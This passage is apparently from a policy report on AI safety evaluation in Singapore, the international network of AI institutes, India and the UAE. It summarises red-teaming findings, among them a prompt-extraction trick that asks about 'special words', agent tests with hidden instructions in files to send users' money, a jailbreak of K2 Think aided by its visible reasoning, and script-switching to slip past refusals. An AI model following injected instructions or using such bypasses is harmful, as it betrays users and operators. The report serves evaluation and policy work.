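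The institute mainly tests how models behave in different languages and cultures and how agents behave when they have tools. It also studies social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. NTU lists safe model design among the institute's research interests, but the institute has published much more about testing than about alignment.

Singapore has written its own testing software. AI Verify, the older toolkit, checks AI systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. Moonshot tests language models, much as Britain's Inspect does. Moonshot and Inspect are both free and come with many public benchmarks installed, so an institute with few engineers can start with either.

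Singapore is also trying to create a market for private testers. In the Global AI Assurance Pilot, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation matched testing companies with firms already using generative AI, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. This should give the testing companies practice on real products, although a bank's customer-service chatbot raises different risks from a new frontier model.

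### Red-teaming in regional languages

In November 2024 IMDA invited specialists in language, culture and AI from nine Asian countries to look for harmful stereotypes in four models: SEA-LION, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Cohere's Aya and Meta's Llama 3.1. The specialists found more than 1,000 prompts in English and regional languages that elicited such stereotypes, and over 300 people joined an online round in December, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*.

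IMDA deserves credit for including Singapore's own model, SEA-LION. But the version on its list was apparently a base model, so comparing its results with those of safety-trained models would be unfair.

A second challenge in 2026 drew more than 80 experts from 14 countries and tested whether people could get AI applications to reveal protected data. The applications' protections were inconsistent, and they were weaker in regional languages than in English, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*. In one example from IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), a model did not treat "special words", "secret phrase" and "protected information" as equivalent in some languages, so an attacker could get past its instructions by asking whether it knew any special words.

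Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, runs a smaller test in Singlish, the local variety of English. Its *Responsible AI Bench* uses 50 prompts taken from web forums and red-teaming, and an automated judge decides whether the model refused, steered the conversation somewhere safer or complied. Models that handle at least 90 percent of the prompts safely are in the top third, and those at 85 percent or below are in the bottom third. If each score is based on 50 prompts, a difference of two or three answers can move a model from the top third to the bottom third.

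### The November 2024 pilot

The network's first joint test was a trial run before its founding meeting in San Francisco. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on three public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and general knowledge in 14 languages.

The institutes used these benchmarks mainly to find out whether three teams would get the same result from the same model. At first, the teams got different results, as Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains. None of the benchmarks measures whether a model is dangerous, and the institutes knew that the first two were already too easy.

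| Institute | Mathematics, correct answers | Reading comprehension score (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

In mathematics, the teams compared their code and the model's answers and traced the problem to their test setups. Their programs extracted the final answer from the text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how long the model could reason. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

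The reading comprehension results differed because of the prompts. The American team told the model to reason before answering and spent extra time refining its prompts, while the other two teams used basic ones. The American figure is therefore closer to what the model can do, and the British figure to what a casual user would get.

This is one of the best arguments for joint testing. If Singapore had tested the model alone, it might well have published 89.9 percent without noticing the mistake. Small institutes with nobody to check their code are especially likely to make such errors.

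In the language test, which the American team ran, the model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given it worked examples only in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Ten languages in February 2025

The second exercise tested whether safeguards work outside English. Singapore led it with Japan, and Britain led a separate set of cyber tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language tests in detail.

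The institutes started with 699 English prompts. Of these, 251 were attempts to override the model's instructions, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and breaches of intellectual property. The privacy prompts included 48 from AnswerCarefully, the Japanese dataset.

Members then produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in all ten languages. An automated judge rated each answer as acceptable or not, and speakers of each language checked those ratings.

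On average, the human markers found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, but every language came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English result.

Some problems were larger than the averages suggest. At least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on some kinds of harm. Both models also handled privacy worse in English than in some other languages.

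Translation also caused problems. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that translation software repeatedly produced Mandarin instead. The institute also judged the answers by Canadian law, under which some prompts no longer made sense. One prompt was meant to test respect for the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so even a fluent translation would test a harmless request.

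The automated judge disagreed with the human markers on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement with human markers |
| --- | --- |
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. For instance, someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model recommended legal advice but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human marker rejected it.

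Human error may explain some of the disagreements, since most languages had few markers, and markers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Still, the disagreement of almost 19 percent in Japanese is larger than the typical gap between English and other languages, so a team that relied on the judge alone could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which languages were safest.

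### Agents in July 2025

The third exercise tested agents in two parts. Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the cyber tests (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

Singapore's part used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay dropped out. The tasks were of three kinds:

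- Some asked the agent outright to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport.
- Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger.
- The rest were innocent but easy to handle badly. An agent might have to post some tweets from a file in which one of the tweets contained a password.

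The tools were simulations, so the agents could not hurt anyone, but the tests were less realistic. Some agents noticed the lack of realism. One made up an identity for a fake US social security number application, while describing the task as an exercise and warning against doing it in real life.

The larger, closed model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23 percent. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail an innocent task by refusing it or using a tool incorrectly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the innocent tasks. A better agent might pass more innocent tasks but also be more capable of completing a fraud.

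Two automated judges marked the agents' work. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than the human markers, though they were stricter in Mandarin. In one case, a judge recorded an outright refusal even though it had noted that the agent had begun the harmful task.

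Kiswahili had been one of the easier languages for the judge in the second exercise, with disagreement of no more than 5 percent. The tasks and judges had changed since then, so a judge that works well on one test in a language may do badly on the next. Institutes need speakers of the language to check a sample of the marks in every test.

Seah and colleagues found a small advantage for English overall, but it did not hold for both models. Each agent attempted each task only once, and a gap of five percentage points is only about eight tasks, so this evidence is too weak to rank the languages.

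The cyber tests are another reason to be cautious about single attempts. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open-weight models on 119 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. One model solved 45 of the 79 exercises in the easier set on some attempts but not on others. With only one attempt at each, its score would have depended partly on luck. Results became steadier over the first five attempts, but the next five added little.

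The institutes also varied the conditions of the cyber tests and found that the choice of exercises mattered most. Doubling the amount of text that the models could process or generate barely helped, and neither changing the prompt nor removing one of the tools had a significant effect. These results suggest that institutes with little money should spend it on repeated attempts and better tasks before paying for very long runs.

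France and South Korea ran their own variations on Singapore's tests. France tried simpler instructions for the judge on a model it hosted itself. South Korea varied the randomness of the models' answers, which made no significant difference, and compared models of different sizes. Larger models were usually safer, but one scored worse than its smaller counterpart at resisting fraud, possibly because the judge made mistakes.

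### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each member did. The table shows how many exercises each member led, helped design or ran models in. The design column includes exercises the member led.

| Member | Led | Helped design | Ran models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
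| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The members that led an exercise also ran its models and wrote the tools for analysing the results. National income does not explain the roles of the other members in the table. Canada is rich but is not recorded as running a model in any of the exercises. Its role was similar to Kenya's: it did translation and marking for Cantonese and Farsi and helped to analyse the cyber tests.

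The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran cyber tests in the third exercise, but there is no record that it helped design them. This is the only real example Adan and colleagues give of execution without design. Running tests is a reasonable way for a new office to learn, especially one that can now order evaluations under EU law.

A country can draw on its researchers for testing capacity, as Australia did in the second exercise. It used experts at Data61, part of the national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). They repeated the Mandarin tests on a different computing setup to see whether the results would change, and Japan did the same with the Japanese tests.

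The table probably understates what some members did. Adan and colleagues warn that "not documented" means only that the reports do not mention a role. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders, so people outside the network cannot tell what the other members contributed. The later reports may also describe the leaders' work in more detail than the other members' work.

Adan and colleagues record Japan's role in the third exercise as translation, marking and analysis. However, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Japan as one of the exercise's three leaders. Japan may have helped to organise the exercise without leading either set of tests.

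Canada may have limited its role because it preferred to contribute linguists and leave the computing to Singapore. If so, the arrangement was efficient, but it did not give Canadian staff practice in running tests.

### Kenya's ten tasks

Kenya is the network's only African member. In the second exercise, its staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. They found that models sometimes gave a warning but still gave some of the harmful instructions.

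Kenya did much more in the third exercise. Its staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools agents would need for them. They also translated tasks into Kiswahili, marked the results and helped analyse the cyber tests. Adan and colleagues count only two members outside the leadership that added new tasks, Kenya and France. France's tasks came from AgentDojo, an existing public benchmark.

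Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks on Moonshot and scored them by its own rules. The ten tasks made up only 6 percent of the set, but members translated the set into other languages, so the French and Korean tests also included Kenyan ideas about fraud. The reports on both exercises list Kenyan staff as authors.

Adan and colleagues classify both roles as extractive collaboration, in which the local side controls neither the rules nor the infrastructure. The term seems harsh for the third exercise, because Kenya chose part of what was tested and received credit for it, and its staff gained experience they could reuse. But the central criticism holds, because Kenya did not decide how to score even its own tasks, and the judges were particularly unreliable in Kiswahili.

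Kenya could probably have run the Kiswahili tests itself at modest cost. Moonshot is free, the prompts from the second exercise are public, and both exercises used open-weight models. Adan and colleagues report that Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no record that it has its own computing power. Rented processors would be enough to repeat the tests in one language, as Japan and Australia did in the second exercise.

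Computing power would not give Kenya a say over the rules, so Adan and colleagues want every member of a joint test to have direct access to the models and to lead the work, including the scoring, on at least one type of harm. Fraud would be a natural choice for Kenya. These changes would make the exercises slower to organise, but they would put the people most likely to notice a scoring error in Kiswahili in charge of fixing it.

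### Other African evaluations

Kenya's two roles are among the twelve African projects in the study. Adan and colleagues classify four as extractive collaboration and five as dependent innovation, in which Africans design the work but rely on others' resources. They classify the remaining three, from Uganda and South Africa, as constrained independence.

Much of the dependent work comes from Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages. Its members translated two English benchmarks into six African languages for a test called Uhura, and used free OpenAI credits to help test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Several authors worked for OpenAI. The researchers were free to publish but could see only the models' inputs and outputs, and OpenAI could have ended the credits.

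Another Masakhane project, IrokoBench, covers 17 languages and relied on five short-term sources of money, computing or model access. AfroBench covers 64 languages and used credits from Google and OpenAI. Its team also produced a smaller version that other researchers can afford to run. This is a practical response to the shortage of resources, since a benchmark is of little use if researchers can't rerun it on newer models.

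Some African researchers have done useful work without running models. Kenyan researchers criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, for neglecting tropical diseases and relying too much on expert opinion. They proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines but did not build it.

None of the twelve projects reports access to a closed model's internals or to any model before release, so their results came too late to affect a company's release decision. Adan and colleagues could include only projects with enough public documents, so the twelve are not a representative sample of African work.

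### What the network has done since

The network has since concentrated on shared methods. At a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, it dropped "safety" from its name and chose Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

In February 2026 the network published UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network's members agreed, among other things, that evaluators should set a clear objective before they start, report how uncertain their results are, consider different languages and cultures, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The network's own agent tests do not meet the last of these standards, because the report on them does not name the models.

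The statement also lists five questions on which members had not agreed:

- whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm
- what evaluators should put first when they lack money, people or time
- how much they can publish without helping people to misuse a model
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a complete AI system, including its tools, and not only the model

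Three institutes later published articles on some of these questions. Singapore's covered testing complete systems, Canada's covered what to publish, and France's covered priorities. The French article advises working out which decision a test could change and then starting with a version that needs few resources, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

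The network finished its first best-practice guide in July 2026. The guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to check automated marks against human ones on a representative sample, which fits the results of the joint tests. It leaves out red-teaming and mostly leaves out agents, and it does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. A new institute could use it to run other people's tests well, but would need outside help to design its own.

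Agreement on methods has not given members a right to test models made by companies in other member countries. The United States belongs to the network, yet in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's institute. NIST (2026), the agency that houses the American institute, had already said in February that the institute would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

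The joint exercises avoided this problem because they mostly used open-weight models and did not need early access.

The network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise. Adan and colleagues looked for one in autumn 2026 and found nothing later than the July 2025 tests. The models in those tests are now well over a year old, so the results are useful mainly for what the institutes learned about testing.

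Singapore and South Korea have since run a smaller joint test that grew out of the third exercise. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 12 ordinary office and personal tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or handling a refund. They tested whether the agents would leak private information by accident, without anyone trying to trick them.

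None of the three agents completed every task correctly and safely. They often finished a task but looked at data they did not need or sent information to the wrong person. A test that checked only task completion would have missed these failures.

The two institutes also tried to fix the scoring problems of the earlier exercises. They replaced a general verdict with 5 to 15 specific yes-or-no questions for each task, such as whether the agent had put a password-like key in an email. If an agent never sent the email, the institutes left that question out of its safety score and recorded how often this happened, so that an incompetent agent would not look safe. The automated judges still misread some of the agents' behaviour.

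Both institutes helped write the scenarios, and each built its own test environment and ran the agents itself. A result that appeared in both environments was less likely to come from a bug in one team's code. The arrangement also gave both countries practice in every stage of the work. Organising this with ten members would be harder, but Singapore could do the same with Kenya, using the ten fraud tasks Kenya has already written.

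## India and the United Arab Emirates

India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) both back national AI models, but neither government appears to have published a safety evaluation of one. India announced a safety institute in January 2025 but had still not formally established it by October 2026. Schwab and colleagues found no evaluation body in the UAE in their August 2026 mapping. The companies and universities that build the models therefore do most of the visible safety work.

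### Sarvam's move from Mistral to its own models

Sarvam AI is a start-up that develops models for Indian languages. It made an earlier model, Sarvam M, by adapting Mistral Small, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, it launched two models that it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The government supplied the computing power through the IndiaAI Mission, its main AI program.

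Sarvam's models have improved but are still far from the frontier. Artificial Analysis gave Sarvam M 8 on its index and the two new models 12 and 18. South Korea's Motif scored 47 a few months later, though that score may come from a different version of the index.

Sarvam used little computing power by frontier standards. Both new models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The larger one uses about 10 billion parameters per token and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 7 × 10^23 operations, about a fourteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

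Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes the company's safety training in one paragraph. Sarvam first wrote a list of risks, including some specific to India, and a specification of how the model should behave, inspired by the "constitutions" that frontier developers have published. It then used automated red-teaming to find prompts that got past the model's safeguards, paired them with safe answers, and trained the model on the pairs.

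This is alignment work done by Sarvam's own staff, but the company's account includes no safety results. Its benchmark tables cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge and agent tasks, so readers cannot tell how often the finished models refuse dangerous requests.

Those results would also be useful because Sarvam kept training the models after the safety training, and training on harmless material can weaken safeguards, as Hawkins and colleagues found in smaller models. The later stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Sarvam lists mathematics, coding, science, web search and tool use as the subjects for this stage. It also left out a common penalty that stops a model from drifting too far from its earlier version. Sarvam may have checked whether this stage weakened the safeguards, but it doesn't report doing so.

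Training from scratch ended Sarvam's reliance on Mistral's parameters, but the company still depends on some outside data. Its chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, said that Sarvam had built everything "from scratch, with no data dependency", according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026). However, Sarvam AI reports that it took some prompts for its later training from open datasets, which is normal practice.

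Sarvam also relied on American models to measure how well its models handle Indian languages. Its staff wrote 110 English prompts and translated them into 22 languages, in both native script and the Latin letters many Indians use for messaging. Claude Opus 4 wrote reference answers, and Gemini 3 compared Sarvam's answers with those of other models. The larger Sarvam model won 90 percent of the comparisons on average.

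Sarvam controlled the design of this test but scored it using models controlled by Google and Anthropic. The win rate also depends on how well Gemini judges answers in languages such as Santali and Manipuri, and Sarvam doesn't report checking Gemini's verdicts against human ones. Automated judges did badly in Hindi and Telugu in the international joint tests, and both languages have far more text online than Santali.

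The test has no safety questions, but someone could easily add them. Using two scripts is a good idea for red-teaming, because a model that refuses a request in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, may comply when the user types the same words in Latin letters. Anyone can run such a test, since Sarvam has released the parameters of both models under a permissive licence.

### BharatGen and the other funded models

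BharatGen is a university consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay. It depends more heavily on public institutions than Sarvam does, and it unveiled new models around the same summit (Madgula, 2026, *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models*). *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* includes it among the projects that train from scratch and release their parameters.

A university consortium like BharatGen could be a good home for safety research. Its academics can publish without worrying about sales, and they have the training data and saved versions of the models, which outsiders usually lack. Some members belong to institutions, such as IIT Madras, that have government grants for safety work. But those grants mostly fund work on subjects other than BharatGen's models, such as detecting deepfakes.

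The Indian government is adding models quickly. By August 2026 it had chosen 20 proposals to support, 12 for large models that handle more than text and 8 for small language models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). In November the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) unveiled EKA-1, Dhr 2B and Dhr 5B. According to webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026), the ministry highlighted their use in secure, offline environments. Later that month it launched Chariot-1, another model built from scratch.

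Offline use protects an organisation's data, but it makes testing before release more important. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can watch for misuse and fix the model quickly. The developer of an offline model may never learn that it has failed, and users may keep running the faulty version for years.

India does not seem to require national models to pass a safety test. No Indian law requires one before release, and official accounts of the models' selection and launch describe their abilities and the computing power they received but mention no safety threshold. Individual grant agreements could still contain such a requirement.

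India's government has been more cautious about at least one foreign model. In January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India could host DeepSeek on its own servers after security checks. Checking national models too would be consistent, since the state has paid for them and wants its departments to use them.

The subsidies would be a simple way to introduce such a check. The IndiaAI Mission offers more than 38,000 processors at ₹65 (about 70 US cents) an hour, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. MeitY could require each team to publish a standard set of safety results before it receives its next allocation. At the subsidised price, 1,000 processor-hours of testing would cost about $700.

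The government could also reserve some computing power for outside testers. By August it had approved 9.3 million processor-hours for 237 projects. One percent of that would be 93,000 hours, more than Singapore used to adapt a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

### India's unfinished safety institute

The IndiaAI Safety Institute has a hub-and-spoke design. The IndiaAI Mission runs the hub, and universities, companies and other research groups join as spokes by taking on projects. The government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser says the institute will do research based on Indian data and suited to the country's social and linguistic diversity.

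This plan makes sense for India because the country has many good computer science departments, and no single laboratory could employ experts in all 22 of its officially recognised languages. But a hub still has to decide what to test, negotiate access to models and combine the results, and India has been slow to build one.

In July 2026 a minister told parliament that the institute "is being established", according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). In October the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said it would fund more safety projects once the institute was formally constituted. The institute does not appear to have published its staff numbers or any model evaluations. For now it seems mostly to fund research, though Schwab and colleagues count it among the world's evaluation bodies.

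The mission has funded 13 projects in two rounds. The first round produced eight projects, on subjects such as:

- machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model
- reducing bias
- protecting privacy
- explaining how AI systems reach their decisions
- tools for auditing algorithms

These subjects come from a written answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of India's parliament. Machine unlearning is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities because, if it worked reliably, a team could remove knowledge of how to make weapons from a model instead of only training the model to refuse.

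A committee chose five of the more than 400 proposals submitted in the second round (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Several deal with deepfakes and forgeries. One examines gender bias in language models for agriculture, and another develops penetration-testing tools to find security weaknesses in language models, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI selects 5 projects to advance safe and trusted AI in country*.

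Deepfakes are a sensible priority because they already cause a lot of harm in India, but a deepfake detector doesn't test whether Sarvam's model will help someone attack a power station. Of the five projects, the penetration-testing one is the closest to red-teaming.

The total was still 13 projects in October 2026, a year after the government announced the second group. A lack of applicants probably doesn't explain the small number. Britain's Alignment Project funded about 60 of its 800 applicants, or one in 13, while India's second round funded about one in 80. Many of the Indian proposals may have been weak, but probably more than the five funded were worth supporting.

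The same ministry, MeitY, oversees the national models and the safety institute, which creates a conflict of interest. Its top civil servant, S. Krishnan, launched Chariot-1 in person, and Shrivastava helps to run the mission that funds both the models and the safety projects. South Korea's institute has the same conflict. A separate budget and a right to publish would help, and the government could arrange both most easily now, before it settles the institute's legal form.

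### Indian researchers outside the institute

Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, which receives funding from the mission, complained in October that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

The complaint may be slightly too strong. In August, AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, and the company Josh Talks launched Voice of India, a platform for testing AI systems in Indian conditions. It covers safety, cultural appropriateness, Indian legal reasoning, speech and document processing, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). Because safety is only one of many subjects it covers, the platform may still fall short of the dedicated benchmark Vatsa wants.

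AI4Bharat would be an obvious spoke for the safety institute because it has years of experience with Indian languages. But it also has close ties to Sarvam, a major developer whose chief executive co-founded AI4Bharat. The institute could use AI4Bharat's test questions but have another group run and score the tests of Sarvam's models.

India has missed some opportunities to learn from other countries. The international network's July 2025 test of agents covered Hindi and Telugu, but no Indian institute took part, and India is not a member of the network. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so Indian testers could have helped a great deal, especially by checking the automated judges for mistakes. They would also have practiced running a test before their own institute opened.

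India could still arrange a smaller test with Singapore, as South Korea did, and Sarvam's open-weight models would be good candidates.

India's government has put more visible effort into getting access to foreign models. In July 2026 it was in talks with the United States about joining Anthropic's Project Glasswing, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). India wanted to use Anthropic's model to look for weaknesses in its critical digital infrastructure. As with the access reportedly promised to Japanese banks, India would be testing its own systems, not the model.

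### Voluntary testing in India

India publishes methods for testing AI but doesn't require anyone to use them. Schwab and colleagues group it with Singapore in this respect. India's 2025 AI Governance Guidelines cover the whole life cycle of a system and recommend human approval before an AI takes critical actions on its own. A committee on AI in finance has also proposed red-teaming and independent audits, but these proposals are not binding.

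India's AI guidelines mention controllability testing, which checks whether people can stop or override a system. Among the 20 jurisdictions they studied, Schwab and colleagues found it mentioned only in India and Australia, where it appears in a framework for New South Wales government agencies. India's guidelines are voluntary, so a developer can skip the test without penalty.

This may change. On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with safety as its most important subject. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that he gave deepfakes as an example and said industry would have to take main responsibility for managing risks. Two weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), he said AI's risks now justified a law. Earlier in the year,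 the government had said it didn't need a general AI law.

The consultation paper was late by early December. MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The delay could be worthwhile if the ministry is rewriting the paper to cover frontier models as well as deepfakes. But if a law required tests, someone would have to check the results, and a ministry without a working institute would have to rely on the developers.

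### Falcon and K2 Think

The UAE has two main centres of model development, both in Abu Dhabi. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research body, has trained its Falcon models from scratch since 2023. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the government founded, developed K2 Think with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company.

TII controls its own training, computing power and release decisions, so it has the means to do every kind of safety research on Falcon. The early models give little sign that such research was a priority. In the model card for Falcon 180B, released in 2023, TII warns of biases learned from the web and recommends that users add their own guardrails before deploying the model. This is fair advice for a raw base model, but it leaves the safety work to companies and agencies that may know much less about the model than TII.

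Counterpoint Research ranked a newer model, Falcon H1, first in its index of national models, but the index does not include safety.

By contrast, MBZUAI and G42 built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They released it in September 2025 as a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* calls it the most significant of the national models based on Qwen and notes that it appeared just months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a huge American-backed data centre project. The UAE was moving closer to the United States on infrastructure while one of its flagship models depended on a Chinese base model.

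The K2 Think team started from the Qwen base model, so it had to supply most of the safety training itself. Its technical report includes a safety section, which is more than many national developers provide. The model averaged 0.75 out of 1 across four groups of tests and scored lowest, at 0.56, on cybersecurity and data protection. Because the team was reporting on its own model, the low score is more believable than a high one would have been.

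The tests did not catch everything. Soon after the release, the security company Adversa AI reported that it had got past K2 Think's safeguards. The reasoning that the model displayed to users revealed some of the rules it was applying, which helped the attackers adjust their next attempt. Visible reasoning helps honest testers for the same reason, so rather than hide it from everyone, MBZUAI could show it to approved researchers and give the public a summary.

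MBZUAI no longer depends on Qwen for this line of models. It trained a 70-billion-parameter model, K2-V2, from scratch and built the second version of K2 Think on it. It also released training data and saved versions of K2-V2, so outsiders can study how the model's behaviour developed, as they can with Switzerland's Apertus.

### Safety research at MBZUAI

Safety researchers at MBZUAI do more than test their own university's models. In *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues, several of them at MBZUAI, published 939 prompts that a responsible model should refuse. They also trained small models to evaluate the answers and found that these did about as well as GPT-4. A group with its own automated evaluator doesn't have to pay an American company for each evaluation, and the company can't change the evaluator in the middle of a study.

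A later dataset, *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (Ashraf, Wang and colleagues, 2024), contains 5,799 questions adapted to the Arab world. Some are direct or disguised attacks, and others are harmless questions that contain sensitive words. The harmless questions matter because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe on a test made up only of attacks.

The researchers marked answers to political questions from both a government's and its opposition's point of view. This is unusually honest, since a government may call a model unsafe for criticising officials, while the opposition may think it unsafe if it refuses to. A state institute in the UAE would probably find it hard to publish both sets of marks.

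The UAE has researchers who can design safety tests, and they work at MBZUAI, the same university as one of the country's main model teams. This makes it easy for them to cooperate with that team but harder to evaluate its work independently. MBZUAI's researchers could instead test TII's Falcon, and TII could test MBZUAI's K2 Think. Neither institution would then be evaluating its own model, though both ultimately depend on Abu Dhabi's government.

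There is much less visible research on whether training makes models trustworthy when nobody is testing them. K2-V2 would suit this research because the university has everything needed to retrain it with small changes.

### Testing duties in the UAE

Most of the UAE's firm testing requirements come from regulators that already supervised the companies concerned. Central bank guidance issued in 2026 calls on banks and other licensed firms to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity each year. Schwab and colleagues describe this as ordinary supplier management, applied to AI because banks now buy it.

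The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, has more elaborate rules. Its data protection commissioner can accredit bodies that certify AI systems, which Schwab and colleagues call the most explicit arrangement for outside certification in their sample. The rules are formally mandatory, but they apply only in the zone, and they require companies to assess their AI systems without adding new limits on what those systems may do.

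Suppose a bank in Abu Dhabi uses a national model to answer customers' questions in Arabic. An outside reviewer would check whether the supplier keeps the bank's data secure. Nobody would have to check whether the model can help a fraudster write convincing messages to the bank's customers, or whether further training has weakened its refusals. A developer with no financial clients would not face the data security review either.

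The UAE federal government's AI ethics principles say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people, but they are advisory. The country's risk-assessment provisions also do not require companies to send their findings to a national authority, so if ten banks each found the same flaw in a model, officials might not learn that it was widespread.

Supervisors can penalize banks that ignore financial rules, which gives those rules an advantage over India's guidelines. India could turn its finance committee's proposals on red-teaming and audits into binding rules for banks. That would be quicker than passing a general AI law, but it would do little about dangers outside finance.

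The UAE's greatest unused strength may be its bargaining power. It will host OpenAI's first international Stargate site, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and has committed $200 billion to AI infrastructure, according to Chatham House. It could use this to bargain for early access to OpenAI's models for safety testing. The testing would require a secure facility and a permanent team. A dozen people from MBZUAI and TII would be enough to start the team, provided that they could publish their findings on Falcon and K2 Think as well as on OpenAI's models.

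## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Among the governments in the table below, only Britain's has both tested frontier models repeatedly and funded alignment research on a large scale. It has no legal power over the developers of those models. Only the European Union can order a developer to submit its model for testing, but its AI Office has done little testing so far.

"Unknown" in the table does not mean "no".

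| Country or bloc | Main national model | Standing evaluation body | Tests it has run itself | State-funded alignment research | Legal power over developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | None released | AI Security Institute | Over 30 frontier models, some before release | Own team and an international fund | None |
| European Union | No single model | AI Office | Joint cyber tests | Unknown | Can order tests, fine companies and restrict models |
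| France | Mistral's (private), from scratch | INESIA | Cyber tests | Unknown | Through the EU |
| Germany | Unknown | Planned | None | Unknown | Through the EU |
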